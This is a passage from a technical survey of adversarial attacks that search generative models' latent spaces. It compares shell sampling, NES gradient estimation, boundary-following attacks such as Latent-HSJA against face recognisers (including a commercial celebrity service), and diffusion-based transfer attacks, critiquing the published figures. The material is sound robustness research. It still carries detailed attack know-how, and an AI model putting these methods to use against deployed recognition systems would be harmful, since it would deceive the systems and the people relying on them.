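Neither search is guaranteed to find an adversarial example, though Zhao and colleagues say both are. They are right that the distance to any example found is an upper bound on the smallest possible one. The outward search never returns to a shell it has left, so it can pass a small region of errors that its samples missed. It may run forever if errors are absent or become ever rarer further out. The shrinking search finds nothing if its starting radius is too small.

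We can calculate exactly how loose the bound is in a simple case. Suppose the code has 100 numbers and the boundary between the two labels is a flat plane at distance 1 from z′. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points straight at the plane, a random vector with length r and direction u (a vector of length 1) crosses the plane when r·u₁ > 1, or u₁ > 1/r.

The squares of the 100 coordinates of u add up to 1, so each averages 1/100, and u₁ behaves much like a normal variable with a standard deviation of 0.1. At r = 1.25, u₁ has to exceed 0.8, which is eight standard deviations. At r = 2.5 it has to exceed 0.4, or four. The exact probability is

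p(r) = C ∫ (1 − t²)^48.5 dt, integrated from t = 1/r to t = 1, with C ≈ 3.96,

which in this range is somewhat lower than the normal curve suggests.

Each shell of 5,000 samples yields 5,000·p(r) hits on average. If the expected hits over all the shells so far add up to H, the probability that the search has stopped is 1 − e^(−H).

| Radius reached | Samples at that radius that cross the plane | Probability of having stopped | Queries so far |
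|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 in 20 million | 0.1% | 1.00 million |
| 2.25 | 1 in 620,000 | 6% | 1.13 million |
| 2.5 | 1 in 59,000 | About 60% | 1.25 million |
| 2.75 | 1 in 11,000 | 99.9% | 1.38 million |

H reaches 0.69 at a radius of about 2.47, in the 247th shell, where the probability that the search has found an error is one half. The typical search therefore makes 247 × 5,000 ≈ 1.2 million queries and returns a code two and a half times as far away as the nearest error. Drawing more samples hardly helps, because the search would need about 2 × 10²³ of them for a single hit at radius 1.25. The gradient points along the first axis from the start, so a search that follows it crosses the plane at distance 1.

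For codes of 64 numbers, the size used for the digits, the same calculation gives a radius of about 2.04 after a million queries. The shrinking search uses fewer queries in the empty inner shells, but it still samples in random directions. If the boundaries of the two digit classifiers were flat, the true smallest changes would therefore be closer to half of 1.24 and 1.61. Real boundaries bend, and when one curves around the starting code, random samples are more likely to cross it, which makes the bound tighter. The ranking of the two classifiers holds if the overestimate is similar for both. This is likely for two networks of the same design but less certain for a network and a forest, because the forest's boundaries in pixel space consist of flat faces and corners.

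### Estimating a slope from scores

Shell sampling needs many queries because it uses each result only to decide whether to stop. Using the classifier's scores makes each query much more informative, since a step that doesn't change the label may still lower the margin.

The random search that takes small steps and accepts only improvements already benefits from this. In the example with the plane, suppose the margin falls steadily as the code approaches the boundary. Each proposal is a step of length 0.1 in a random direction. Half of the proposals would bring the code closer, and each accepted one advances it by 0.008 on average. The code crosses the plane after about 125 accepted steps, or 250 queries. By then it has drifted about 1.1 sideways, so it is about 1.5 from where it started.

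Meißner, Fröhlich and Geierhos (2023), in *Keep It Simple*, use this kind of local search to edit photographs of faces rather than to attack a classifier. They look for one vector d that strengthens a chosen attribute, such as apparent age, when added to the latent code of any face and weakens it when subtracted. The vector starts at zero. In each round the program draws a random face and a random sign, adds noise to d, and shortens the result if it exceeds a maximum length. It keeps the new vector if the new edit scores better than the old one on a separate network that rates attributes.

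Gradients were available for this task, but the gradient method needed 39 GB of graphics memory for one large face generator, while the local search needed 12 GB. Running times were similar and the results were comparable. Meißner and colleagues also had to adapt the noise to the latent space. In one space, the standard deviations of the coordinates ranged from 0.03 to 8.04, so adding equal noise to every coordinate would barely change some and push others far outside their usual range. An attack in the same space would need the same precaution. Replacing the attribute rating with the target classifier's margin would turn the method into an attack. Because each round uses a new face, this attack would find a single direction that fools the classifier on many faces, rather than the nearest error for one face.

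Another option is to estimate the gradient by finite differences, changing each number in the code slightly in turn and measuring how the score changes. If the score is linear, 101 queries give the exact gradient for a code of 100 numbers. Applying the same method to the pixels of a 256 × 256 colour image would take 196,609 queries.

Natural evolution strategies, or NES, estimate the slope from fewer queries by nudging all the numbers at once. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017) applied NES to attacks on image classifiers for this reason. The method replaces the loss L(z) with its average over a cloud of nearby codes,

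L̄(z) = E[L(θ)], where θ = z + σu and u is standard normal noise.

This average is an integral of L(θ)·π(θ|z), where π is the normal density centred on z. Only π depends on z, and its formula is known, so the attacker can differentiate it without differentiating the classifier. The gradient of any density equals the density times the gradient of its logarithm. For this one, the gradient of the logarithm is (θ − z)/σ², which equals u/σ. The result is

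∇L̄(z) = E[L(z + σu)·u]/σ.

In practice the search replaces the expectation with an average over q random directions and queries each direction both ways:

ĝ = (1/(2qσ)) Σ [L(z + σu_k) − L(z − σu_k)]·u_k.

The estimate ĝ weights each direction by how much the loss changes along it. Querying in pairs cancels the value of L at z itself, which would only add noise. The search then takes an ordinary descent step with ĝ in place of the gradient. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 pairs per estimate with σ = 0.05, so each step takes 30 queries. It uses only the sign of each number in ĝ, so every number in the code moves by the same amount.

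With a linear loss, the cosine of the angle between ĝ and the true gradient is about

√(q/(q + d − 1)).

For 15 pairs and a code of 100 numbers, this cosine is 0.36. It falls to 0.17 for a code of 512 numbers, and to 0.009 for the pixels of a 256 × 256 colour image. Having few dimensions therefore clearly helps a search that has to estimate its gradient, whether or not it helps one that can compute it. Even with a cosine of 0.36, a code moving in the estimated direction in the example crosses the plane at a distance of about 2.8, after 30 queries. Repeated estimates do better because their errors partly cancel while the correct component accumulates.

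Averaging also makes NES usable where the loss has no slope. The output of a forest with five trees changes only in jumps, so a tiny change to the code usually has no effect on it. The average over many codes sampled around the current one changes smoothly, provided that σ is large enough for some of the samples to cross a threshold. If σ is too large, the estimate describes the wider surroundings instead of the current code.

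NES fits the definition of a trajectory-based search, despite its name, because it discards its samples after each step and carries only the centre forward. *AdvFlow* (2020) was an early use of NES in a latent space, in this case the latent space of a normalising flow, an invertible generator. According to Chen and colleagues, AdvFlow then pulls each decoded image back to within a small distance of the original, so its results are ordinary perturbations rather than unrestricted adversarial examples.

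### Following the boundary from labels alone

A small step from an ordinary code rarely changes the label, but on the boundary between two classes about half of all small steps do. The search can find such a place by taking one code that the classifier gets right and one that it gets wrong, and repeatedly halving the line between them. It then draws N small random vectors around the boundary point z_b and averages them:

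n̂ = (1/N) Σ φ(z_b + σu_k)·u_k.

Here φ is +1 if the classifier is fooled and −1 otherwise. Multiplying by φ leaves vectors that lead into the region of errors unchanged and reverses the others, so n̂ estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

This works well on a flat boundary. The cosine between n̂ and the true perpendicular is about 1/√(1 + (π/2)(d − 1)/N), so matching the accuracy of scores takes π/2 (about 1.57) times as many random directions with labels. Because NES uses two queries per direction and this method uses one, labels taken at the boundary can match paired scores for the same number of queries, although the search also needs queries to locate the boundary. In the example, 30 labels give a cosine of about 0.4.

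The table compares one estimate from each method for the plane at distance 1 in 100 dimensions. It excludes the ten or twenty queries needed to find a first error and locate the crossing.

| Search | Output it uses | Queries | Distance at which it crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling in shells | Labels | 1.2 million | 2.5 |
| Perpendicular estimated on the boundary | Labels | 30 | 2.5 |
| NES with 15 pairs | Scores | 30 | 2.8 |
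| Local search with random steps of 0.1 | Scores | 250 | 1.5 |
| Finite differences | Scores | 101 | 1.0 |
| Gradient | Weights | None | 1.0 |

A flat boundary and a linear score favour every method that estimates a slope, so the gaps are probably smaller in practice. But the gap between the first two rows is so large that there seems to be little reason to sample in shells when a search can follow the boundary.

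### Latent-HSJA

Na and colleagues applied this idea to latent codes in 2022. Their method, Latent-HSJA, adapts HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), which follows the boundary through pixel space. The attacker has a source photograph of person A and wants an image that still looks like A but that a face recogniser labels as person B.

An encoder first turns photographs of A and B into codes for the face generator StyleGAN2. The search starts from B's code, which the classifier labels as B, and repeatedly halves the line towards A's code until it reaches the boundary. It estimates the perpendicular to the boundary from the classifier's labels, steps into B's region and halves the line towards A's code again, which usually brings it to a boundary point nearer to A. It repeats this until the queries run out. Each code has 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers, far more than in the example with the plane, so even a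 rough estimate of the perpendicular takes many more queries.

The search keeps only candidates that the classifier labels B, so its success rate is always 100%, and it is judged by how closely the final image resembles A. Na and colleagues tested this on a face recogniser with 307 identities, using LPIPS, which measures the visual difference between two images from the internal features of a neural network. After 500 queries, the difference was 0.164 for Latent-HSJA and 0.313 for the pixel version. After 20,000 queries, the pixel version was closer to A, at 0.029 compared with 0.049 for Latent-HSJA. On a second measure, the similarity of the two faces, the pixel version was already ahead at 10,000 queries.

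A plausible reason for the reversal is that the nearest errors lie outside the set of images the generator can produce, where only the pixel search can reach them. The latent search quickly finds a fair likeness but can improve little after that. Na and colleagues suggest combining the two, with the latent search first. Their comparison also favors the latent search, because they compared its result with the decoded version of A's code but compared the pixel search's result with A's photograph. The comparison therefore leaves out the encoder's errors for the latent search. They also observed that a small distance between codes did not always produce an acceptable image.

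The attack also took about 20,000 queries per image to work on Clarifai's service, which recognised more than 10,000 celebrities. The resulting images were less similar to the source than those made against the researchers' own recogniser, with an average LPIPS difference of 0.125 over five pairs of photographs.

An attacker without a photograph of B can draw random codes to look for a starting point. Na and colleagues drew 1,000 random faces from a generator trained on a different collection of photographs, and the classifier's labels for them covered 183 of the 307 identities. With 80,000 faces, the labels covered 305. The researchers warn that a face may get its label because it resembles the person, so it is suitable as a starting point but not as an adversarial example.

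### Latent Geometric Chords

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, from May 2026, changes both the path along the boundary and the way a code becomes an image. The method, LGC for short, uses an autoencoder trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. It adds the difference between two decoded images to the photograph x₀, whose code is z_s, and submits

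x₀ + G(z) − G(z_s),

with pixel values clipped to the allowed range. When the search submitted G(z) alone, the results were blurred and had distorted colours.

When any wrong class will do, the search runs as follows:

1. Move from z_s in a random direction until the label changes, then halve the line back to the boundary. Call this point z_b.
2. Estimate the perpendicular n̂ at z_b from 30 labels. Later rounds use more, in proportion to the square root of the round's number.
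3. Draw a semicircle that has the line from z_s to z_b as its diameter and lies in the plane containing that line and n̂.
4. Find a point on the semicircle where the classifier is still correct, and repeatedly halve the arc between that point and z_b until it gives a new boundary point. Return to step 2.

The points z_s and z_b are the ends of the semicircle's diameter, so no point on the semicircle is further from z_s than z_b is, and a round can never move the boundary point away from z_s. If the boundary is flat and n̂ is exact, the nearest boundary point also lies on the semicircle, because the lines from it to z_s and z_b meet at a right angle. One round would then find the smallest possible change. With a noisy n̂ or a curved boundary, the search takes many rounds. The first round uses 30 labels and each later round uses more, so 10,000 queries allow about 60 rounds at most.

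When the classifier must return a particular wrong class, the search starts from a photograph of that class. It first subtracts the autoencoder's reconstruction error for x₀, so that adding the error back later doesn't distort the picture. If the resulting code isn't classified as the desired class, a gradient optimiser adjusts it for up to 50 steps to reduce a classification loss. Those steps need a differentiable classifier, and if that is the classifier under attack, this part of the attack needs more than its labels.

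The closest comparison is with CGBA, which searches along the same kind of semicircle but in pixel space, here restricted to low frequencies. The table gives averages for the standard ImageNet classifier ResNet-50 over 200 photographs, or over 200 pairs when the attacker chose which wrong class to aim for. Each cell gives SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images, followed by the LPIPS difference.

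| Queries | CGBA, any wrong class | LGC, any wrong class | CGBA, chosen class | LGC, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.682 / 0.342 | 0.977 / 0.049 | 0.373 / 0.624 | 0.701 / 0.358 |
| 2,500 | 0.757 / 0.279 | 0.993 / 0.023 | 0.345 / 0.643 | 0.819 / 0.242 |
| 5,000 | 0.824 / 0.217 | 0.996 / 0.017 | 0.330 / 0.652 | 0.906 / 0.144 |
| 10,000 | 0.892 / 0.147 | 0.997 / 0.015 | 0.326 / 0.651 | 0.960 / 0.075 |

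These differences are large and appear across most of the classifiers tested. Some of the paper's claims are stronger than its results support. The abstract reports an LPIPS difference below 0.01 after 5,000 queries, but the averages for attacks towards any wrong class lie between 0.010 and 0.019. It also claims a sixfold reduction in perturbation size for attacks towards a chosen class. That is true relative to CGBA, with Euclidean lengths after 10,000 queries of 12.8 for LGC and 77.9 for CGBA, but the pixel version of HSJA reached 21.6, so the reduction relative to it is only 1.7-fold. Against a vision transformer, with any wrong class allowed, CGBA found smaller perturbations than LGC (1.7 against 3.1), although LGC's images scored better on both similarity measures.

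A variant called LGC-H bisects the angle between the current direction and n̂ instead of following the arc. Its designers proposed it for sharply curved boundaries, which they expect when the attacker chooses the target class. In their main tests of such attacks on ImageNet classifiers without adversarial training, the original LGC found smaller perturbations on average at every query budget. With a different autoencoder for the vision transformer, LGC-H had the smaller average at every budget.

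LGC appears to overtake Latent-HSJA on faces, but the two methods were probably tested on different classifiers and photographs. The figures for Latent-HSJA are identical to those that Na and colleagues had published four years earlier. For identity recognition, LGC's LPIPS difference after 10,000 queries was 0.003, compared with 0.053 for Latent-HSJA. For gender recognition, LGC was behind at 1,000 queries, with 0.111 against 0.052, and ahead by 3,000. The two papers also seem to use SIM for different measures, face similarity in one and structural similarity in the other, which makes LGC's near-perfect SIM scores hard to interpret.

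Latent-HSJA returns an output of the generator, which may differ from the source in expression or lighting, whereas LGC returns the original photograph with a small change added. LGC's autoencoder also has no prior that would mark some codes as implausible. LGC is therefore closer to a pixel attack with unusually smooth noise than to a search for unrestricted adversarial examples.

### The cost of stopping on the boundary

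Both methods finish at a point where the classifier is barely fooled. Chen and colleagues found in November 2026 that saving such images as ordinary 8-bit files, which rounds every pixel value, can undo the attack. They adapted Latent-HSJA to the latent codes of a diffusion model and ran it against ResNet-50 on 1,000 photographs. After 360 queries per image, the classifier still labelled 37.9% of the results correctly. After 7,200 queries, it labelled 45.2% correctly. The longer search brought the images closer to the originals but kept them on the boundary, and rounding returned many of them to the correct class.

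A search that used the classifier's scores estimates the gradient much as NES does, but compares each nudged code with the current one instead of querying in pairs. It left the classifier correct on 20.8% of images after 360 queries and on 10.3% after 720, which is a tenth of the longest budget for Latent-HSJA. Its images were also slightly closer to real photographs on a standard measure.

Some of this gap probably comes from Latent-HSJA stopping at the boundary, not from the lack of scores. Moving slightly past the boundary before saving the image, or rounding each image before querying it, should protect the result from rounding while reducing similarity only a little. LGC also returns a boundary point, and it often changes the photograph very little, so rounding could be an even greater problem for it.

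## How is the search run through the autoencoders and denoising steps of diffusion models?

A GAN turns a code into an image in a single pass. In a latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, a denoising network first turns random noise into a code, and an autoencoder's decoder then turns that code into an image. A search can act on either stage. For a 256 × 256 pixel image, the code is a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers at each position, or 4,096 numbers for 196,608 pixel values. Each position corresponds to a block of 8 × 8 pixels, so a search can change one part of the image and leave the rest almost unchanged, which the short code of a GAN rarely allows.

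The denoising network learns from codes mixed with noise. At noise level t, the mixture is

z_t = √ᾱ_t·z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t)·ε,

where z₀ is the clean code, ε is standard normal noise and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. Generation runs the other way, from pure noise to a clean code, typically in 20 to 50 steps. Most of the attacks below use a deterministic sampler called DDIM, which computes

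z_{t−1} = a_t·z_t + b_t·ε_θ(z_t, t, C).

Here ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise and C is the text prompt in numerical form. The constants a_t and b_t depend only on the noise schedule; a_t is slightly above 1 and b_t is negative. DDIM inversion runs the rule backwards from a real photograph to get a noisy code, from which the sampler can approximately restore the photograph. A search can therefore change the clean code, any of the noisy codes, the initial noise or the prompt.

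Most of these attacks rely on transfer. The attacker computes gradients on a substitute classifier and shows the target only the finished image. This takes no queries, but it works only if the two classifiers make similar mistakes.

### Moving the autoencoder's code

Latent Transfer Attack, which Shaar and colleagues published in March 2026, skips the denoising and searches only the autoencoder's codes:

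1. Encode the photograph x at 256 × 256 pixels to get z₀, and set z = z₀.
2. Decode z and make four copies of the result. Resize each to a random size between 224 and 288 pixels and crop it near the centre, with a random shift of up to 8 pixels.
3. Compute the substitute's loss on each copy, −log of its confidence in the correct class, and average the four.
4. Take a step on z that raises this loss while lowering a penalty on pixel changes above 16/255.
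5. After every tenth step, blur the difference z − z₀ slightly. Stop after 150 steps.

The steps use Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number.

The random resizing and cropping is there because the decoder produces 256-pixel images and most classifiers take 224-pixel ones, so an attack that works on the decoded image may not survive the conversion. The penalty discourages large pixel changes. Clipping them instead would not work, because re-encoding the clipped image would not give a code that reproduces it exactly. The blur removes small artefacts that build up in the grid over many steps.

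Shaar and colleagues tested combinations of these parts with ResNet-50 as the substitute network. LPIPS again measures the visual difference from the original photograph.

| Parts in use | Average success | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding and decoding, no search | 10.2% | 0.118 |
| Search alone | 96.8% | 0.369 |
| Search with resizing and cropping | 98.1% | 0.387 |
| Search with blur | 82.0% | 0.204 |
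| Search with blur, resizing and cropping | 90.3% | 0.237 |
| All parts, including the pixel penalty | 89.9% | 0.235 |

Resizing and cropping adds only 1.3 points on its own, but it recovers more than half of the loss caused by the blur. The pixel penalty makes almost no difference. Shaar and colleagues attribute the attack's transfer to the smooth, broad changes that the decoder tends to produce, and they show that these changes are smoother than those of pixel attacks. But the blur reduces transfer even though it makes the changes smoother still, so smoothness can't fully explain the transfer. The size of the changes probably matters too.

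The main test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and nine classifiers. Average success was 89.9% with ResNet-50 as the substitute, 92.4% with ResNet-152 and 98.4% with VGG-16. These averages include the substitute, on which success was 100%. The next table excludes the substitute and includes DiffAttack, a method from *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) that searches through the denoising steps.

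| Substitute | Latent Transfer Attack | Best pixel attack | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 88.7% | 82.2% | 45.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 91.5% | 89.4% | 56.1% |
| VGG-16 | 98.3% | 76.7% | 61.8% |

With either ResNet as the substitute, a pixel attack called P2FA did better than Latent Transfer Attack on every other convolutional network. Latent Transfer Attack's advantage came from vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, it succeeded 71.3% of the time on the transformer ViT-B/16, compared with 49.5% for the best pixel attack. Shaar and colleagues used a single random seed for all runs, so the variation between runs is unknown. This leaves some doubt about the two-point lead with ResNet-152, but little about the lead of more than 20 points with VGG-16.

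### Does the pixel budget hold?

A larger problem with the comparison is that the pixel attacks kept every change within 16/255, and Latent Transfer Attack did not. Under that limit, the root-mean-square change can't exceed 16 levels out of 255. The average image quality that Shaar and colleagues report for Latent Transfer Attack corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 20 levels with the two ResNets as substitutes and 29 with VGG-16, which had the highest success rate.

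The penalty is too weak to prevent this. If every pixel value exceeded the budget by a further 16/255, or 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty would rise by 10 × 0.063 = 0.63. Halving the substitute's confidence in the correct class would offset 0.69, which is more than that increase. So changing the budget from 4/255 to 32/255 left average success between 89.5% and 89.9%.

A strict budget would leave the search little room. Encoding and decoding a photograph without any attack already changes it by about 13 levels (root-mean-square), so many unattacked reconstructions would probably exceed a limit of 16. An attack could avoid this by taking the difference between two decoded images and adding only that to the photograph, as Latent Geometric Chords does.

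The decoder did not make the images look natural either. Shaar and colleagues showed eight people 50 images from each of several methods, one at a time, and asked whether each was original or modified. They judged 91.5% of the untouched photographs to be original, compared with 57.0% of DiffAttack's images, 19.0% of Latent Transfer Attack's, and 19.2% and 11.5% of those from two pixel attacks. Eight people are too few for a precise ranking, but the gap between DiffAttack and the other attacks is wide.

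A likely reason is that the decoder must be able to reproduce almost any photograph in detail, so it can also produce many images that no one would take for a photograph. In Stable Diffusion, most of the information about which codes decode to natural-looking images is in the denoising network, which Latent Transfer Attack never uses. Searching an autoencoder's outputs therefore doesn't limit the search to natural images, with or without a pixel budget.

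### Moving one noisy code

DiffAttack uses the denoising network in its search. It inverts a photograph through 5 of 20 steps, then adjusts the resulting noisy code for 30 iterations. Each iteration runs the five denoising steps, decodes the result, computes the substitute model's loss and backpropagates the loss gradient to the noisy code.

The denoiser filters the attack through the sampling rule. If the search added δ to z_t and the network's noise estimates stayed the same, δ would reach the clean code multiplied by 1/√ᾱ_t, which is 2 when ᾱ_t is 0.25. But δ changes the estimates, and because b_t is negative, the sampler subtracts the part of δ that the network predicts as noise and keeps the part it treats as image content.

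To measure what this contributes, Chen and colleagues compared a simplified DiffAttack with the same search on pixels, limited to changes of 16/255. Both attacks used Inception-v3 as the substitute. Ten other classifiers had an average accuracy of 90.2% on the unaltered photographs, 74.5% after the pixel attack and 66.5% after the latent one. For four classifiers trained to resist attacks, average accuracy was 68.0% after the pixel attack and 46.9% after the latent one. The pixel attack was clearly stronger only against the substitute, where it reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with 10.9% for the latent attack. On MobileNet-v2 the two were about equal.

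The full method adds two terms to the loss. The first acts on the denoising network's cross-attention, which links words in the prompt to regions of the image. The prompt is the name of the photograph's class, and the term spreads the attention evenly over the image so that the network no longer associates the object with its name. Adding this term lowered the other classifiers' accuracy by only another 1.1 points. The second term preserves the layout by keeping the network's self-attention, which links regions of the image to each other, close to that of the unaltered photograph.

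Inverting the photograph further back gives the search more freedom but leaves more steps in which the picture can change. Chen and colleagues measured image quality with FID, which compares a collection of images with real photographs (lower is better). FID was 57.8 for the original photographs, 66.7 after an attack through five steps and 97.9 after one through ten. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) treats visual consistency and attack strength as conflicting goals for the same reason.

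DiffAttack was about as strong as the best pixel attacks of 2023, but the results of Shaar and colleagues show that newer ones are much stronger. It also transfers poorly when the attacker wants a particular wrong class. With VGG-19 as the substitute, other classifiers returned that class for 0.1% of the images. A step size ten times as large raised this to 3.7%, but FID rose to 147. The pixel attacks reached at most 0.6%.

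### Correcting the course at every step

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, an AAAI paper, that attacks like DiffAttack perturb one code and then run the remaining steps without correction. They compared the network's noise estimates on an attacked path and a clean one, and found that the estimates diverge as denoising proceeds. The network was trained on codes with the right amount of noise for each step, so a code that has drifted away from these leads to a worse estimate, which makes the next code drift further.

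Their method, HAM, adjusts the code at each of the last 12 of 30 denoising steps:

1. Invert the photograph through 12 steps and store the clean path's code z*_t at every step.
2. From the current code z_t, run all the remaining steps as a trial, decode the result and compute the gradient of the substitute's loss. Add 0.9 times the accumulated gradient from earlier steps.
3. Remove the part of this gradient that is parallel to the network's noise estimate.
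4. Move every number in the code up or down by the same amount, according to the sign of its gradient. The amount is 0.035 at first and shrinks as the noise does.
5. Restore the mean and standard deviation of each channel to those of the clean path.
6. Take one real denoising step and return to step 2, until no noise is left.

Step 5 is the correction for drift. With μ and σ for a channel's mean and standard deviation, it replaces the code with

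μ(z*_t) + σ(z*_t)·(z_t − μ(z_t))/σ(z_t).

This takes almost no computation, but Stable Diffusion's codes have only four channels, so it controls just eight quantities in a code of thousands of numbers. Like the penalty of Kotuliak and colleagues, it can't detect an implausible pattern in a code with the right mean and variance.

HAM also works without a prompt. Earlier attacks estimate the noise with and without the prompt, then amplify the difference. Wang and colleagues argue that an ambiguous prompt can move the latent code in the wrong direction, so they replace the layers that process the prompt with a second pass of self-attention. In their tests, this lowered FID from 69.7 to 62.9 but did not improve transfer by itself. Chen and colleagues had found that the prompt helped DiffAttack transfer, so dropping it may involve a trade-off.

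The following results are averages over five runs and nine classifiers, excluding the substitute. ACA is an earlier attack that changes the initial noise.

| Substitute | DiffAttack | ACA | HAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.4% | 63.9% | 66.6% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 59.4% | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 34.5% | 62.3% | 56.1% |
| Swin-B | 59.7% | 63.2% | 63.4% |

The 10–20% improvement in transfer given in the abstract is relative to DiffAttack. In percentage points, the gains range from 3.7 to 21.7. ACA did better than HAM with Inception-v3 and about as well with Swin-B, but it changed the pictures far more, with an LPIPS above 0.7 compared with about 0.2 for HAM. Against eight defences, HAM succeeded 67.1% of the time on average, ACA 62.1% and DiffAttack 60.7%.

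These results do not show that adjusting many codes is better than adjusting one, because HAM also differs from DiffAttack in its momentum, projection and treatment of the prompt. The ablation starts from a version that already adjusts the code at every step, so it does not include a single-code version with the same additions.

HAM is nevertheless faster than DiffAttack and ACA. It took 21.6 seconds per image, compared with 29.9 for DiffAttack and more than 200 for ACA. HAM's trial runs pass through 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 denoising steps, while DiffAttack's 30 iterations pass through 150.

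### Moving the prompt or the initial noise

*SD-NAE* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) generates new images from prompts instead of altering photographs. It gives Stable Diffusion a prompt such as "A high-quality image of a cat". The model represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a vector called an embedding. The search changes only the embedding of the class word, such as "cat", and keeps the initial noise fixed. It follows the gradient of the classifier's loss back through the decoder, all 20 denoising steps and the text encoder.

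Lin and colleagues chose ten classes that ResNet-50 recognised reliably in generated images. They ran 20 searches for each, always from an image that the classifier labelled correctly. A search succeeded if any image from its 20 gradient steps fooled the classifier while the researchers still recognised the intended class. They compared four things that a search could move:

| What the search moves | Success |
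|---|---|
| Embedding of the class word | 43.5% |
| Encoded text of the whole prompt | 20% |
| Initial noise | 10% |
| Code of a GAN, with the loss of Song and colleagues | 14% |

They suggest that the long chain of denoising steps weakens the gradient for the initial noise, and that changes to the encoded prompt are partly wasted on meaningless tokens. The step size may also have been too small. Adam changes each number by about the step size at every step. For the class word this was 0.001, so 20 steps change a number by roughly 0.02 at most. Numbers in the initial noise are about 1 in size. If the search over the noise used the same setting, it changed them by only about 2%, and the 10% would be weak evidence of what a longer search could find.

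The GAN was BigGAN, a strong image generator trained on ImageNet. Some searches hardly changed the image, and others produced nonsense images. Song and colleagues reported much higher success rates, but they attacked simpler images and left out failed starts, which the 14% includes. *AdvDiff* (2023) also cites sensitivity to small changes in the code as its reason for abandoning GANs, and instead steers the denoising of a diffusion model towards a wrong label.

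Adversarial examples made by changing the text transfer less well to other classifiers. Chen and colleagues tried a version of DiffAttack that alters the encoded prompt instead of the noisy code. It fooled the Inception-v3 substitute slightly more often, but the other classifiers kept an average accuracy of 80.1%, compared with 65.4% when the search changed the code. They suggest that text controls broad meaning but has little effect on local detail. SD-NAE attacked the same classifier it took its gradients from, so its 43.5% doesn't conflict with this result.

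Later methods extend both ideas. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) adds momentum to the search over token embeddings. *VENOM* (2025) starts from random noise or a reference image and pushes the latent code towards a misclassification during denoising. It adjusts when and how strongly it pushes to keep the image from degrading.

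### The memory bill

Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every denoising step to compute a gradient, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. DiffAttack needed 14 GB for one 224-pixel image, while simple pixel attacks needed about 0.3 GB and finished in 0.2 seconds. SD-NAE used about 22 GB and took about a minute for an image of only 128 × 128 pixels. When its searches succeeded, they usually did so within ten gradient steps, so stopping early would save time but not memory.

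Some attacks avoid the chain altogether. *SCA* (2024) reports that computing the exact gradient overflows memory, and that earlier attacks estimated it with a shortcut called skip gradient. Rearranging the formula for the noisy code gives

z₀ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t)·ε)/√ᾱ_t.

If the noise estimate ε is held constant, the whole chain reduces to multiplication by 1/√ᾱ_t, so the attacker only needs to compute the gradient for the clean code and rescale it. But the gradient then no longer accounts for what the denoiser will remove.

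The exact alternative is to recompute the intermediate results when the backward pass needs them. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) tested this on a defence that also refines an image over many steps. Memory use stayed constant and running time doubled, whereas ordinary backpropagation exceeded the graphics card's memory after 150 steps.

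Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, make the denoising reversible by running two copies of the code. Each step updates the first copy with a noise estimate computed from the second, then updates the second from the updated first copy. Because each update uses a copy that is still available afterwards, the program can undo it exactly and recover earlier codes instead of storing them. This reduced peak memory from 37.9 GB to 13.1 GB, while average success barely changed, from 67.1% to 67.3%.

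With the memory saved, IDATA can invert the photograph through 20 of 50 steps and adjust the single noisy code that results. It averages the grid over 2 × 2 blocks and changes only this coarse pattern, which has a quarter as many numbers as the full grid. This restriction reduced the LPIPS difference from 0.162 to 0.143.

Pan and colleagues did not compare IDATA with HAM, but the two papers used the same photographs and share nine target classifiers for each of three substitutes. Averaged over those nine, IDATA succeeded 62.8% of the time with ResNet-50 as the substitute, 38.9% with Inception-v3 and 65.6% with Swin-B, while HAM succeeded 66.6%, 56.1% and 63.4% of the time. The comparison is reasonable because the papers' results for DiffAttack on these classifiers differ by less than 1.5 points, although their results for ACA with Inception-v3 are 26 points apart. HAM leads clearly with Inception-v3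 and narrowly with ResNet-50, and IDATA leads with Swin-B, so a search that moves a single code can still compete with one that makes corrections at every step.

Both approaches hold up well against defences that add noise to an incoming image and then denoise it. The best known of these defences is DiffPure, which works on the same principle as Defense-GAN. With Mixer-B as the substitute network, DiffPure reduced IDATA's success rate by 6.8 points and a pixel attack's by 52.4. One explanation is that IDATA's images have already passed through a denoiser, so a second one removes little. Large, smooth changes seem to be enough to survive the defence even without a denoiser. Latent Transfer Attack never uses one, but in tests by Shaar and colleagues with ResNet-50 as the substitute, it still succeeded against DiffPure 63.9% of the time, compared with 35.5% for DiffAttack.

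## How does the search change for text, graphs and driving scenes?

An attacker can't backpropagate through a sentence generator, even with the weights of both networks, because the generator picks whole words. At each position, its decoder computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary and outputs the most probable one. If "dog" has a probability of 0.6 and "cat" 0.3, a small step that changes these to 0.59 and 0.31 leaves the sentence unchanged, so the slope of the loss is zero. At the point where "cat" overtakes "dog", the word changes abruptly and the slope is undefined.

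Where text gives no gradient to follow, an attacker can sample latent codes at random, search over the words themselves, or blend words so that there is a gradient again. Only the first method is a latent-space search, although researchers often cite all three together.

### Sampling the codes of a sentence autoencoder

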